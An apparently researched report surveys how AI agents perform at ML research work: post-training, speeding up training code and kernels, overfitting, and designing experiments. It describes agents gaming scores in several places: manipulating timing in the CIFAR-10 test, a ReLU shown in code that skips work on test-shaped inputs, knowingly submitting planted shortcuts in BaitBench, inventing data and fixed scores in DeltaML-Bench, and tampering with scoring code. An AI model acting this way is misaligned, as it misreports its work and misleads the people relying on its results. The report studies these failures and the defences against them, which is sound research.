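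A newer agent isn't always a better choice for this work. In preliminary runs, Lim and colleagues found Opus 4.6 more reliable than Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, whose results either varied widely or came from training on the test data.

Each of these scores comes from a model trained for that one test. A developer needs a single model with all of these skills, and improving one skill can weaken another. Some newer projects address this. In *Athanor* (2026), for instance, a team of agents works for days on one general model, which is then scored on different tests from those used during the work.

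### Starting from a finished model

*MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder starting point, Qwen3-Omni, which has 30 billion weights and handles images, sound and video as well as text. The model's developer had already post-trained it, so the agents couldn't gain much by teaching it to follow instructions.

Six agents each worked on eight tasks, including answering questions about videos and repairing software using pictures. They had eight processors and 24 hours per run, and did three runs per task. Unlike in PostTrainBench, the agents tested their checkpoints on one set of questions and their final score came from another. In 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and task (52%), the submitted models were worse on average than the original model.

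| Agent | Average change, in percentage points | Tasks with a worse score, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.73 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash | +0.09 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.27 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.76 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.12 | 8 |

The 52% depends heavily on Opus 4.8, which made the model worse on every task. For the other five agents, the figure is 17 out of 40, or 43%. Ten of the 25 losses are also smaller than half a point, and counting only changes of at least one point leaves 14 losses and 13 gains. So it would be more accurate to say that the agents had little reliable effect than that they usually did harm.

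Some scores fell sharply, however. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 11 points on one of the video tasks. Its best result, a gain of 5 points on a task that combines sound and video, is doubtful because D is the correct answer to 92% of the test questions, so a model can do well by learning to favour D. Training for one task could also damage other skills. After Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash trained the model on questions about images, the model's score on a sound test fell by almost 10 points.

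The agents could have avoided a loss by submitting the original model whenever they had nothing better. Liu and colleagues built a controller, MMResearch, that does roughly this, keeping the original until a new checkpoint scores higher on the development questions. It also gives the agent a structured memory and a fixed research procedure. They report that it raised Opus 4.8's scores by up to 7.75 points. But on three of the four tasks they tried, including the one with that gain, the final score exactly matched the original model's, so the controller mostly prevented losses on those tasks. On the fourth, which used image questions, it beat the original by about 2 points.

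Agents also had trouble picking their best checkpoint. In one run on image questions, Opus 5 produced a checkpoint that scored 48.6% on the final test but submitted one that scored 43.3%. Part of that gap is luck, because Liu and colleagues picked out the better checkpoint after seeing the final scores. In a run by Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash, two checkpoints each answered 62 of 137 development questions correctly, so the agent couldn't tell which was better. It submitted the one that turned out to be 0.9 points worse.

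### Training from scratch

Agents can also work on pretraining, by writing and tuning the code that trains a small language model from random weights. This may be a poor test of their skill, because researchers have published many complete programs for training small language models, and an agent with internet access could copy one. Rank and colleagues make a similar point about post-training, where the standard code is so common online that models have already seen it in training.

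A company that wants a working model may not care whether the training recipe is new, and much of an engineer's job is choosing a good recipe, adapting it to the hardware and getting it to run. But a high score from a known recipe is poor evidence that agents can make language models better than people already know how to. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests looking instead at public contests with a long record of human improvements, such as the NanoGPT speedrun. An agent has to add something to what people have already found to beat the current record there.

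Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, is a simple tool for making such improvements. It runs on one graphics processor and uses a small language model from his nanochat project. The agent edits the training code, does a short training run, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. *Training a language model from scratch with e-INFRA AI agents* (Slanináková, 2026) describes running autoresearch on the services of e-INFRA CZ, a Czech provider of research computing.

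Short runs let the agent try many ideas with little compute, but they also limit which improvements it can find. If each run has a fixed time, a smaller network can perform better because it trains on more text, even though a larger one would do better in a longer run. The agent also discards any change that helps only after many more updates. The edits it keeps still have to be tested by training a large model to learn whether they help there.

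Agents don't always keep such a loop going. In a July talk, *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) described an experiment in which agents tried to beat an existing record. Every nine or ten hours, Claude Code reported that it could not improve the record further and stopped until Bakouch told it to explore a new direction. Because he couldn't watch it constantly, it sat idle for about a third of the time. Codex worked almost without a break.

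## Can an agent make existing training code faster?

Agents can make slow training code many times faster, but they gain much less on code that experts have already tuned. In an internal Anthropic test in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster. In a July 2026 test that started from a record-holding program, the best agent cut the training time by 7.6%, and two others couldn't reduce it.

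This kind of work suits agents because the target is fixed and progress is easy to measure. After each change, the agent only has to check that the network still reaches the required accuracy or loss and see how long training took. With a small program, each attempt takes seconds or minutes, so the agent can try hundreds of ideas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 and concluded that the model, like other leading ones, is especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of objective feedback.

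### Where the time goes

Training time is roughly

number of updates × time per update

and an agent can try to reduce either.

One way to shorten each update is to use less precise numbers. Networks often store their numbers in 32 bits but rarely need that much accuracy. Recent Nvidia processors have Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply matrices much faster at lower precision, and one line of PyTorch switches them on for 32-bit networks:

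```python
torch.set_float32_matmul_precision('high')
```

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, put the gain at up to eight times for large matrix multiplications.

An agent can also speed up code by combining operations. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Suppose a network multiplies an array by one number, adds another, and replaces negative values with zero. Three separate kernels would each read the whole array from memory and write it back, for six passes in total. A fused kernel does all three steps with one read and one write, so it can be up to three times faster. Fusing the kernels makes little difference if the arithmetic takes more time than moving the data.

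Data loading can also leave the processor idle. If preparing a batch takes 30 milliseconds and training on it takes 50, doing one after the other takes 80 milliseconds per update. Preparing the next batch while training on the current one cuts that to 50.

Reducing the number of updates usually requires a better optimiser or learning-rate schedule. Some changes affect both the number of updates and the time each one takes. For example, training on smaller images makes each update faster, but the network may need more updates to reach the same accuracy.

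These gains multiply, so halving both parts makes training four times faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to a fixed loss on eight H100 processors. The starting program took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record later fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, about 19 times faster. The changes included a new optimiser called Muon, 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer and attention that covers shorter stretches of text.

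### Experts and agents in 2024

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, was an early comparison of agents with human experts on this kind of work. Its seven environments include one for speeding up a training script and one for writing a fast GPU kernel. The human baseline comes from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

With two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents could write and test code much faster than a person, but they gained less from extra time.

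A comparison at a single time limit can therefore favour either side. METR (July 2026) proposed a measure that doesn't require choosing a time limit. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which it and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the human does on larger ones.

Anthropic has since reported that its recent models beat the best human results on many of its own automated research tasks. Those tasks differ from RE-Bench's, so we can't infer from these results how the models would compare with METR's experts after 32 hours.

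### Catching up with the NanoGPT records

The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark has 19 tasks, each based on the step from one NanoGPT speedrun record to the next. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these tasks. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average.

Hints helped some models considerably. With pseudocode for the next record's changes, o3-mini recovered about 40% of the speedup. Its best result was 46%, when it also had a plain-language description and a short paper about the changes, so it missed more than half of the speedup even when told what to do. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, perhaps because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs.

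The agents also had trouble building on their own work. Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini attempt the records in order, starting from the original program and then using its own code from each record to attempt the next. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second, and none of the third. When it started from the human program instead, it recovered about 60% of the second. An agent that has to improve its own code repeatedly may therefore do much worse than its scores on separate tasks suggest.

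Those models are now old, and newer agents have beaten human records in one version of the contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The agents could change only the optimiser, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 updates, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

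That is a 2% improvement, and it took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of H200 time, or 19 months on one processor. With so many runs to choose from, some of the gain could be luck. The contest also measures speed in updates rather than seconds, so an optimiser that needs more computation per update could win without saving any time. But the human record was already well tuned, so even a small real gain would be notable.

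METR has its own version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which puts tighter limits on the agent. Mythos 5.1 did considerably better on it than Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. METR thinks it is plausible that Anthropic trained the models specifically for tasks like this one, so the result may overstate the models' skill at speeding up other code.

### Saving fractions of a second on CIFAR-10

In July 2026, researchers tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on another well-tuned program. The goal was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one A100 processor. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens each, without internet access. The fastest known program took 1.98 seconds.

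Fable 5 cut this to 1.83 seconds, mainly by starting training on images shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 24 × 24, then moving to 28 × 28, and finally to full size. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full-size ones, so the early updates take much less compute. This trick is common in training on the larger ImageNet collection, but the published CIFAR-10 records had not used it. Fable 5 used it in four of its five runs.

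Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve the 1.98-second program, so the researchers gave them an older one that took 2.59 seconds. Both models considered shrinking the images but never tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that the fastest versions of the older program already did something similar.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cut the measured time by about 23% from this easier start. The researchers attribute most of that to training for 9 to 9.75 epochs instead of 10.5. But they had lengthened the training themselves so that the starting program would reliably reach 94%, so some of the gain came from removing this safety margin. The explanation also seems incomplete, since even cutting training to 9 epochs saves only about 14% of the work.

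All three models also lowered their measured times in ways the researchers count as specification gaming, Fable 5 most persistently. The table shows how two of these methods would have changed Fable 5's best result.

| Version | Training time | Reduction from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Record-holding program | 1.978 s | – |
| Fable 5's legitimate changes | 1.828 s | 7.6% |
| Also preparing the data before the clock starts | 1.766 s | 10.7% |
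| Also selecting faster machines | 1.726 s | 12.7% |

The starting program prepared its data during the timed part of the run. Fable 5 moved this work outside the timed part, which made the comparison unfair. It also resubmitted effectively the same program until it ran on a faster machine, and added an untimed 60-second pause to let the processor cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds. Fable 5 treated moving the data preparation as a fair improvement, but it distinguished the pause and the choice of machine from its "genuine" speedups.

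The 7.6% figure is fairly reliable, because the researchers removed the gaming and ran the final program 200 times. Fable 5's measured improvement during the test was 22%, but that came from only a few trials per program and a slightly different timing method, so gaming doesn't explain the whole difference.

Starting from a record also made it harder for models to succeed from memory. Early trials showed that Fable 5 had memorised the whole 1.98-second program, and the other two models had memorised the 2.59-second one. If the test had started from a simple, slow program, the models could have achieved large speedups just by recalling these solutions.

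### Writing faster GPU kernels

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models 250 pieces of PyTorch code, ranging from single operations to complete networks, and asked for faster GPU kernels that did the same job. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the PyTorch version. For example, a correct kernel that is 1.5 times as fast counts towards fast_1 but not fast_2.

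The best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems at first, according to the summary in *AutoSci* (2026). On short chains of operations, DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch 36% of the time with one attempt and 72% after ten rounds of revision with feedback.

By 2026, models seemed to be well ahead of PyTorch. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual rules. But Zhang and colleagues found that these rules made the kernels look better than they were. PyTorch was running without the Tensor Core setting described above, so a kernel could appear much faster just by switching it on. The test inputs also contained no negative numbers, and GPT-5.5 exploited this when it had to write ReLU, the operation that replaces negative values with zero. In simplified form, its code did this:

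```python
def relu(x):
    if x.shape == TEST_SHAPE:
        return x          # right only if nothing is negative
    return real_relu(x)
```

The function did no work on the test inputs and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch.

Zhang and colleagues switched on the Tensor Cores for PyTorch and repeated the correctness tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. The average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's. The table shows results from May 2026, using the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. The speeds are geometric means, so one kernel that is twice as fast and another that is half as fast average out to 1.

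| Model | Speed relative to PyTorch | Problems solved correctly | Problems where it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

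The averages understate how useful the kernels could be, because an engineer can time both versions and keep PyTorch's whenever it is faster. The slow kernels would then waste only the time spent testing them, and GPT-5.5 would still speed up about half of the problems. However, 28% of its correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch, which could make some of them unusable for large networks.

The results also depend on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of operations, compared with 0.85 in the main test. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare against PyTorch's own compiler, which fuses many kernels automatically and would have been harder to beat.

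Their test didn't let models run or revise their code, so an agent would probably do better, though perhaps not much better on speed. Zhang and colleagues cite KernelBenchX, another 2026 benchmark, as evidence that revision often repairs kernels without making them faster. Their test also covered only the forward pass, in which a network makes its predictions, but training needs kernels for backpropagation too. Newer benchmarks cover other parts of the job. *D2K-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can turn an expert's design into an efficient kernel.

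### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

The largest reported gains on training code come from a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. In this test, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The last column of the table shows how long a one-hour run would take after each average speedup.

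| Who did the work | Speedup | Time for an hour-long run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3× | 20 min |
| Skilled person, after 4–8 hours | 4× | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17× | 3 min 32 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 1 min 46 s |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52× | 1 min 9 s |

Opus 4 saved 40 minutes of the hour, while the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview saved only 37 seconds. That step could still let someone running thousands of experiments fit in about 50% more of them.

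Anthropic describes Claude's progress on this kind of work as going from "super helpful to superhuman in under a year." The comparison supports this for a person with one working day, if Anthropic is right that a person would reach a fourfold speedup in that time. Anthropic gives no estimate for a week or a month. The claim may not hold over those longer periods, because human experts on RE-Bench overtook the agents when both had more time.

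*When AI builds itself* also leaves out the starting code, the hardware, how long Claude worked, how many attempts it made and which changes produced the gains. Without the starting code, readers can't tell how much of the 52-fold speedup came from fixing obvious waste. Anthropic acknowledges that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and puts more weight on the comparison between models.

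That comparison does show rapid improvement, since the task stayed the same. Progress was less steady on a separate task, in which Claude had to speed up a GPU kernel. The best speedups over the starting code were 252 times for Opus 4.5, 190 times for Opus 4.6 and 399 times for Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't run its automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many of them.

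### From faster code to faster research

Anthropic also warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup. Companies carefully tune the code for their large training runs because small savings are worth a lot of money, so there is probably much less waste to remove. Improvements to a small program may also fail at a larger scale, though some do work. Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and Zhao and colleagues note that it later proved useful for much larger language models.

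Even a real 52-fold speedup of training would have a limited effect on research if other work takes most of the time. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If a fraction f of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose training runs take up 30% of a project's time. Making them four times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.29. Making them 52 times faster raises this only to 1.42, and even instant training would give only 1.43. This assumes that researchers run the same experiments. They might instead use the faster code to run many more, which could lead to better results without shortening the project.

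Mythos 5.1 was impressive on METR's speedrun but below expert level on a task that required open-ended research and a written report. METR suspects that much of AI research and development gives sparser and more expensive feedback than these tests do. An agent can rerun a two-second program hundreds of times in an afternoon, but when a single experiment takes weeks, it has to pick a good one before it sees any results.

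## How often do agents raise the score without improving the model?

An agent that can test hundreds of versions in an afternoon has hundreds of chances to find one whose score overstates how good it is. How often the agent submits such a version depends largely on whether the test offers a shortcut. In an August 2026 test with shortcuts planted in the data, seven agents relied on them in 57% of runs. In another study, where agents saw only their scores on a large validation set, almost all of their gains carried over to new data.

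### Four kinds of unearned score

| Kind | What happens | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to a visible validation score | The agent keeps changes that happen to suit those particular examples | A second held-out set |
| Picking the luckiest run | The agent keeps the best of many runs that differ only by chance | New runs with fresh seeds |
| Training on test data | The network learns the test's own questions or answers | A second held-out set, or a log of the files that the training program read |
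| Exploiting a flaw in the scoring | The score rises for a reason that has nothing to do with a better model | A scoring program that the agent can't change, and a review of its code |

Even a careful researcher who follows every rule can overfit or pick a lucky run. Training on test data breaks the rules of almost any test, though an agent can do it by accident if a dataset it downloads contains the test questions. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring is called specification gaming or reward hacking, and it ranges from using a leaked column to making up a result.

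Researchers differ on what they count as reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of faults in AI testing, warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. For example, a rate of 50% on one benchmark and 10% on another may measure quite different behaviour.

### The luckiest of ten runs

Suppose an agent runs the same program ten times. The scores average 70 and vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. If they follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will be about 71.5 on average, so an agent that reports only that run gains 1.5 points without changing anything. The effect grows with the number of runs, but more and more slowly:

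| Identical runs | Average lead of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |

Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of ten variants is truly 1 point better and the other nine are equal, the better one scores highest about a third of the time. Averaging four seeds per variant halves the standard deviation and raises that chance to about two thirds, but it takes four times as much compute.

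Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds removes the effect, because the new scores average 70 again. The new average must exclude the original run, since averaging it with three new runs would give about 70.4, which still includes some of the luck.

Scoring on a second held-out set removes the luck from the particular test examples, which was nearly all of the luck in Jordan's long training runs. But a checkpoint that is better by chance will stay better on the second set, so showing that the code has improved still requires training again with fresh seeds.

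Agents sometimes raise the score without improving the model. A Hacker News commenter noticed that the last "kept improvement" on a chart of autoresearch's progress came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137.

### Reusing one validation set

Agents that repeatedly check their scores on one validation set seem to overfit to it less than one might expect. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus agents work on eight datasets of tables, images and text. The agents made as many as several hundred attempts per dataset, and after each one they saw their validation score but not the validation examples. For all eight datasets, their scores on a hidden test set stayed close to their validation scores.

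The researchers' explanation is that good training methods can be described briefly. They summarised each of the agents' 41 successive best models in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had only the training data. In 38 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

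The agents did just as well when the scoring program reported only whether a new model beat the previous best. This restriction also allows a guarantee. Suppose an agent makes 50 submissions, of which seven set a new best. The first always does, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible histories. The validation data can influence the agent only through this history, and for an accuracy score the error is at most

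√( ln(2N / δ) / 2n )

where N is the number of histories, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For the seventh improvement, with δ of about 0.007 and 5,000 examples, the bound is 4.7 percentage points. With 100 examples it is 33 points, which is no use to anyone. All eight validation sets in the study had at least 5,000 examples or, for the language task, 5 million tokens. The reassuring result may not hold for agents that choose between checkpoints on a hundred or so questions.

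Agents can overfit to the validation set when they have access to its examples. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on the validation set than on hidden data. The agents often trained on the validation data. The researchers wanted to provoke overfitting and made it easier on several tasks by using small validation sets or wrong labels, so the result doesn't show how often agents overfit in ordinary work.

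Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, measures the same problem over longer runs with newer models. Agents have 24 hours for each of 29 research tasks and can submit as often as they like. They see a validation score each time, while a hidden test scores every new best submission. The benchmark averages both scores over the 24 hours and compares them:

relative gap = (validation − hidden test) / the larger of the two

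A validation average of 0.60 and a hidden average of 0.54 would give a gap of 10%. The formula uses absolute values in case a score is negative. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 had to make a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. At one point its best validation score rose while its hidden score fell, so a user who trusted the validation score would have replaced a better program with a worse one.

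Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. The hidden data might just be harder. The validation figure also comes from the best of many submissions, so it partly reflects the luck described above. Comparing the gap on an agent's first submission, before any feedback, with the gap on its last would help separate these causes.

Bespoke Labs has products in this field, and benchmarks like AutoResearchExam help it promote them, so independent results would be useful. These should be feasible, since the official program for running the benchmark has been available since 15 September, according to the company's *Introducing AutoResearchExam*.

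### Shortcuts planted in the data

To find out how often agents take a shortcut they could ignore, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, generated artificial tables in which the agent had to predict one column from 50 others. The agent could score its predictions on a public test set as often as it liked, and the researchers kept another set hidden. Each of the three tasks had a shortcut that worked only on the public set:

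- In the group task, rows come in groups, such as several readings from one device, and each group has its own random offset. The same groups appear in the training and public sets, so an agent can look the offset up. The hidden set has new groups.
- In the duplicate task, every public test row is nearly identical to four training rows with the same answer. The hidden set has no duplicates.
- In the coin-toss task, the labels are random, so nothing can predict them and the honest accuracy is about 50%. A much higher score can only come from fitting the public labels.

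The group shortcut is tempting because it cuts the typical error by roughly a third, though this advantage disappears on new groups. The 50 columns account for 40% of the variance in the answers, the group offset for another 40%, and noise for the rest. A perfect model that uses only the columns therefore leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, while a model that also looks up the group leaves about 25%.

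Half of the runs used a basic prompt, and the other half used the same prompt plus a rule that gains from leakage, duplicates or overlapping groups do not count. Two language models then judged whether each submission relied on the shortcut.

| Agent | Basic prompt | With the rule | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
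| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% | 57.1% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Its rate in the remaining runs was 46.8%.

The type of task affected shortcut use most. Agents used the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on the group task, 72.5% on the duplicate task and 16.3% on the coin-toss task. The overall rate fell from 71% for tables of 100 rows to 48% for tables of 100,000, but larger tables didn't help on the group task. The added rule made a clear difference only for GPT-5.4 and, to a lesser extent, Sonnet 4.6. Neither asking agents to record whether each experiment was valid nor moving two of the models to a different scaffold had a clear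 effect.

These rates measure how often the submitted model depended on a shortcut, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count ordinary optimisation that ended up relying on a shortcut. On the duplicate task, a method that copies the most similar training row would exploit the duplicates even if the agent never noticed them. On the group task, the basic prompt didn't mention that the hidden set would contain new groups, and using a group's past results is normal practice when a model will be used on the same groups.

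Judging by their notes, many agents knew they were taking a shortcut. Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs. In 291 of these, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success, and in another 113 it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted it anyway. Sonnet 4.6 raised such doubts in 35% of its cases and DeepSeek in 1%. The added rule made agents state doubts more often even in pairs of runs where they used the shortcut both times, so part of its effect was on how agents described their work rather than on what they submitted.

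### Invented results in research code

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) uses 48 tasks from published machine-learning projects, which are closer to daily research than artificial tables. The agent gets the paper, its code, the data and one H100 processor, and has to beat the published result. The August 2026 paper tests two models from 2025, each with two scaffolds. One scaffold, Modular, is based on METR's. The researchers built the other, ARG, which searches through many branches of a solution.

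Each model had either four six-hour runs or two twelve-hour runs per task. The table shows the share of runs that beat the published result and the share that an automated audit flagged as gaming.

| Model and scaffold | Success, 6 hours | Gaming, 6 hours | Success, 12 hours | Gaming, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 10.9% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 0% | 49.0% | 0% |
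| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 33.3% | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 0% | 19.8% | 0% |

The ARG scaffold raised GPT-5's success rate from 9.4% to 33.9%, and longer runs raised it to 49.0%. But two long runs beat the published result at least once on 56% of tasks, compared with 62.5% for four short runs. With twelve hours, Sonnet 4 in the Modular scaffold gamed the test about twice as often as it succeeded.

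Most of this gaming was cruder than in BaitBench. Among 45 flagged runs, 23 replaced the real data with made-up data, 15 replaced the required network with a trivial one, and 12 returned a fixed score. Some runs did more than one of these. In one run, Sonnet 4 spent over four hours trying to train a network to predict molecular properties. It ran into missing packages, crashes and time limits, and eventually even loading PyTorch hung. It then invented a dataset, altered its records to pass the automatic checks, and reported an error 59% lower than the published one.

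The zeros for ARG cover 576 runs, but there are reasons to doubt them. Moukpe and colleagues didn't measure how often their audit misses gaming, and the scoring program runs an evaluation function supplied by the agent. Some of ARG's gains also look suspiciously large. GPT-5 with twelve hours reportedly cut the error on one forecasting task by 40% and nearly doubled the published score on a news-summarising task. These may be real improvements, but a leak or a changed evaluation that the audit missed could produce the same results.

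The success rates may include some gamed runs. On one task, all four six-hour runs by Sonnet 4 in the Modular scaffold count as both successes and gaming, and their average improvement was zero.

### Why agents do it

Unclear instructions explain some of the cheating. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from the PostTrainBench instructions, including the ban on training on test data, and a Claude agent cheated in four of five runs. But in BaitBench, even when the prompt included the rule against shortcuts, each of the seven agents used them in more than a fifth of its runs, and five did so in more than half. Clearer instructions would reduce shortcuts in some models but have little effect on others.

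Reinforcement learning may also teach models to exploit flawed tests, because developers use it to reward code that passes a test, even if the test wrongly accepts bad work. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one family of models on one benchmark, so it is suggestive at most. It is consistent with the BaitBench runs in which agents identified the problem and submitted the result anyway.

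Sometimes the test is flawed. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found that agents had discovered the solution to a cybersecurity exercise in a settings file, where someone had left it by accident. Such a flaw gives agents an opportunity but doesn't explain why they take it.

Technical failures may also make gaming more likely. In DeltaML-Bench, 89% of the gaming runs had repeated technical failures, but the paper doesn't give the figure for honest runs. Failures are common in this kind of work, so the rate in honest runs could be nearly as high.

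I think training is the most important cause, because it best explains why agents game the score in ways they recognise as invalid. But nobody has yet varied the training, the instructions and the test separately on the same tasks.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to keep the scoring program out of the agent's reach. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) let agents based on two small models edit their own scoring code, and found tampering in half of the runs. Each model ran as two different agents and had a tampering rate of exactly half, so one agent may have tampered every time and the other never. Scoring with a clean outside copy of the code stopped the tampering from working, but made the typical run 25% to 31% longer.

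Locking the scoring program doesn't stop an agent from training on test data. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that either tampered with the scoring or exploited leaked test data. Locking the scoring program stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test files stopped only the leakage, so a test needs both defences.

Developers can apply similar defences during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading a model's code in a separate environment, removing files that could reveal the solution, and using a second model to check passing code for reward hacking. Hacks that the second model detects earn no reward. A model trained this way may learn to write hacks that the second model misses.

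Judges also make mistakes. On 25 BaitBench runs, chosen mostly because they were hard to classify, each of the two judges agreed with the human verdict 19 times. Mistakes matter more when the penalty is severe, as in PostTrainBench, where a run with a detected violation gets the base model's score.

Bertran and colleagues treat a result as suspect if a fresh agent can't reproduce it from a short description and the training data, so the check doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. With 128-token descriptions, the check caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. It requires at least one more training run per result, which takes little compute for a small classifier but a great deal for a large language model.

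A hidden test set takes less computing but uses up data that could have gone into training, and it exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut is absent from the hidden data. Prasad and colleagues deliberately removed the shortcuts from their hidden data. If a programmer splits a real table at random, the same groups and near-duplicates usually end up in the training, validation and hidden sets, and the shortcut works on all three. Splitting by group, or by date when the model will have to predict the future, avoids this, but someone has to know which rows belong together.

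## Can an agent plan experiments and find a new training method?

Agents can plan useful experiments when they have a score to improve and known methods are enough to improve it. They do much worse on open research questions, and they struggle to match a good new training method they haven't seen. In an October 2026 test, the best agent achieved 15% of a published method's gains, or 35% on a generous reading. In another test from the same month, Claude Opus 5.5 used its experiments more efficiently than human experts.

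### Two unpublished research questions

An open research question has no built-in score, so someone has to judge the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked one of that paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewer has already spent months on the question.

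They chose not to rely on blind peer review because it is noisy and easy to game. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. This shows that the system can succeed, but not how reliably.

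Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas question asks whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's weights.
- The TabPFN question concerns networks that predict a column of a table after reading some labelled rows, with no further training. Their accuracy drops without warning when new data differ from those rows. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a drop without knowing the right answers and ignores harmless changes in the data.

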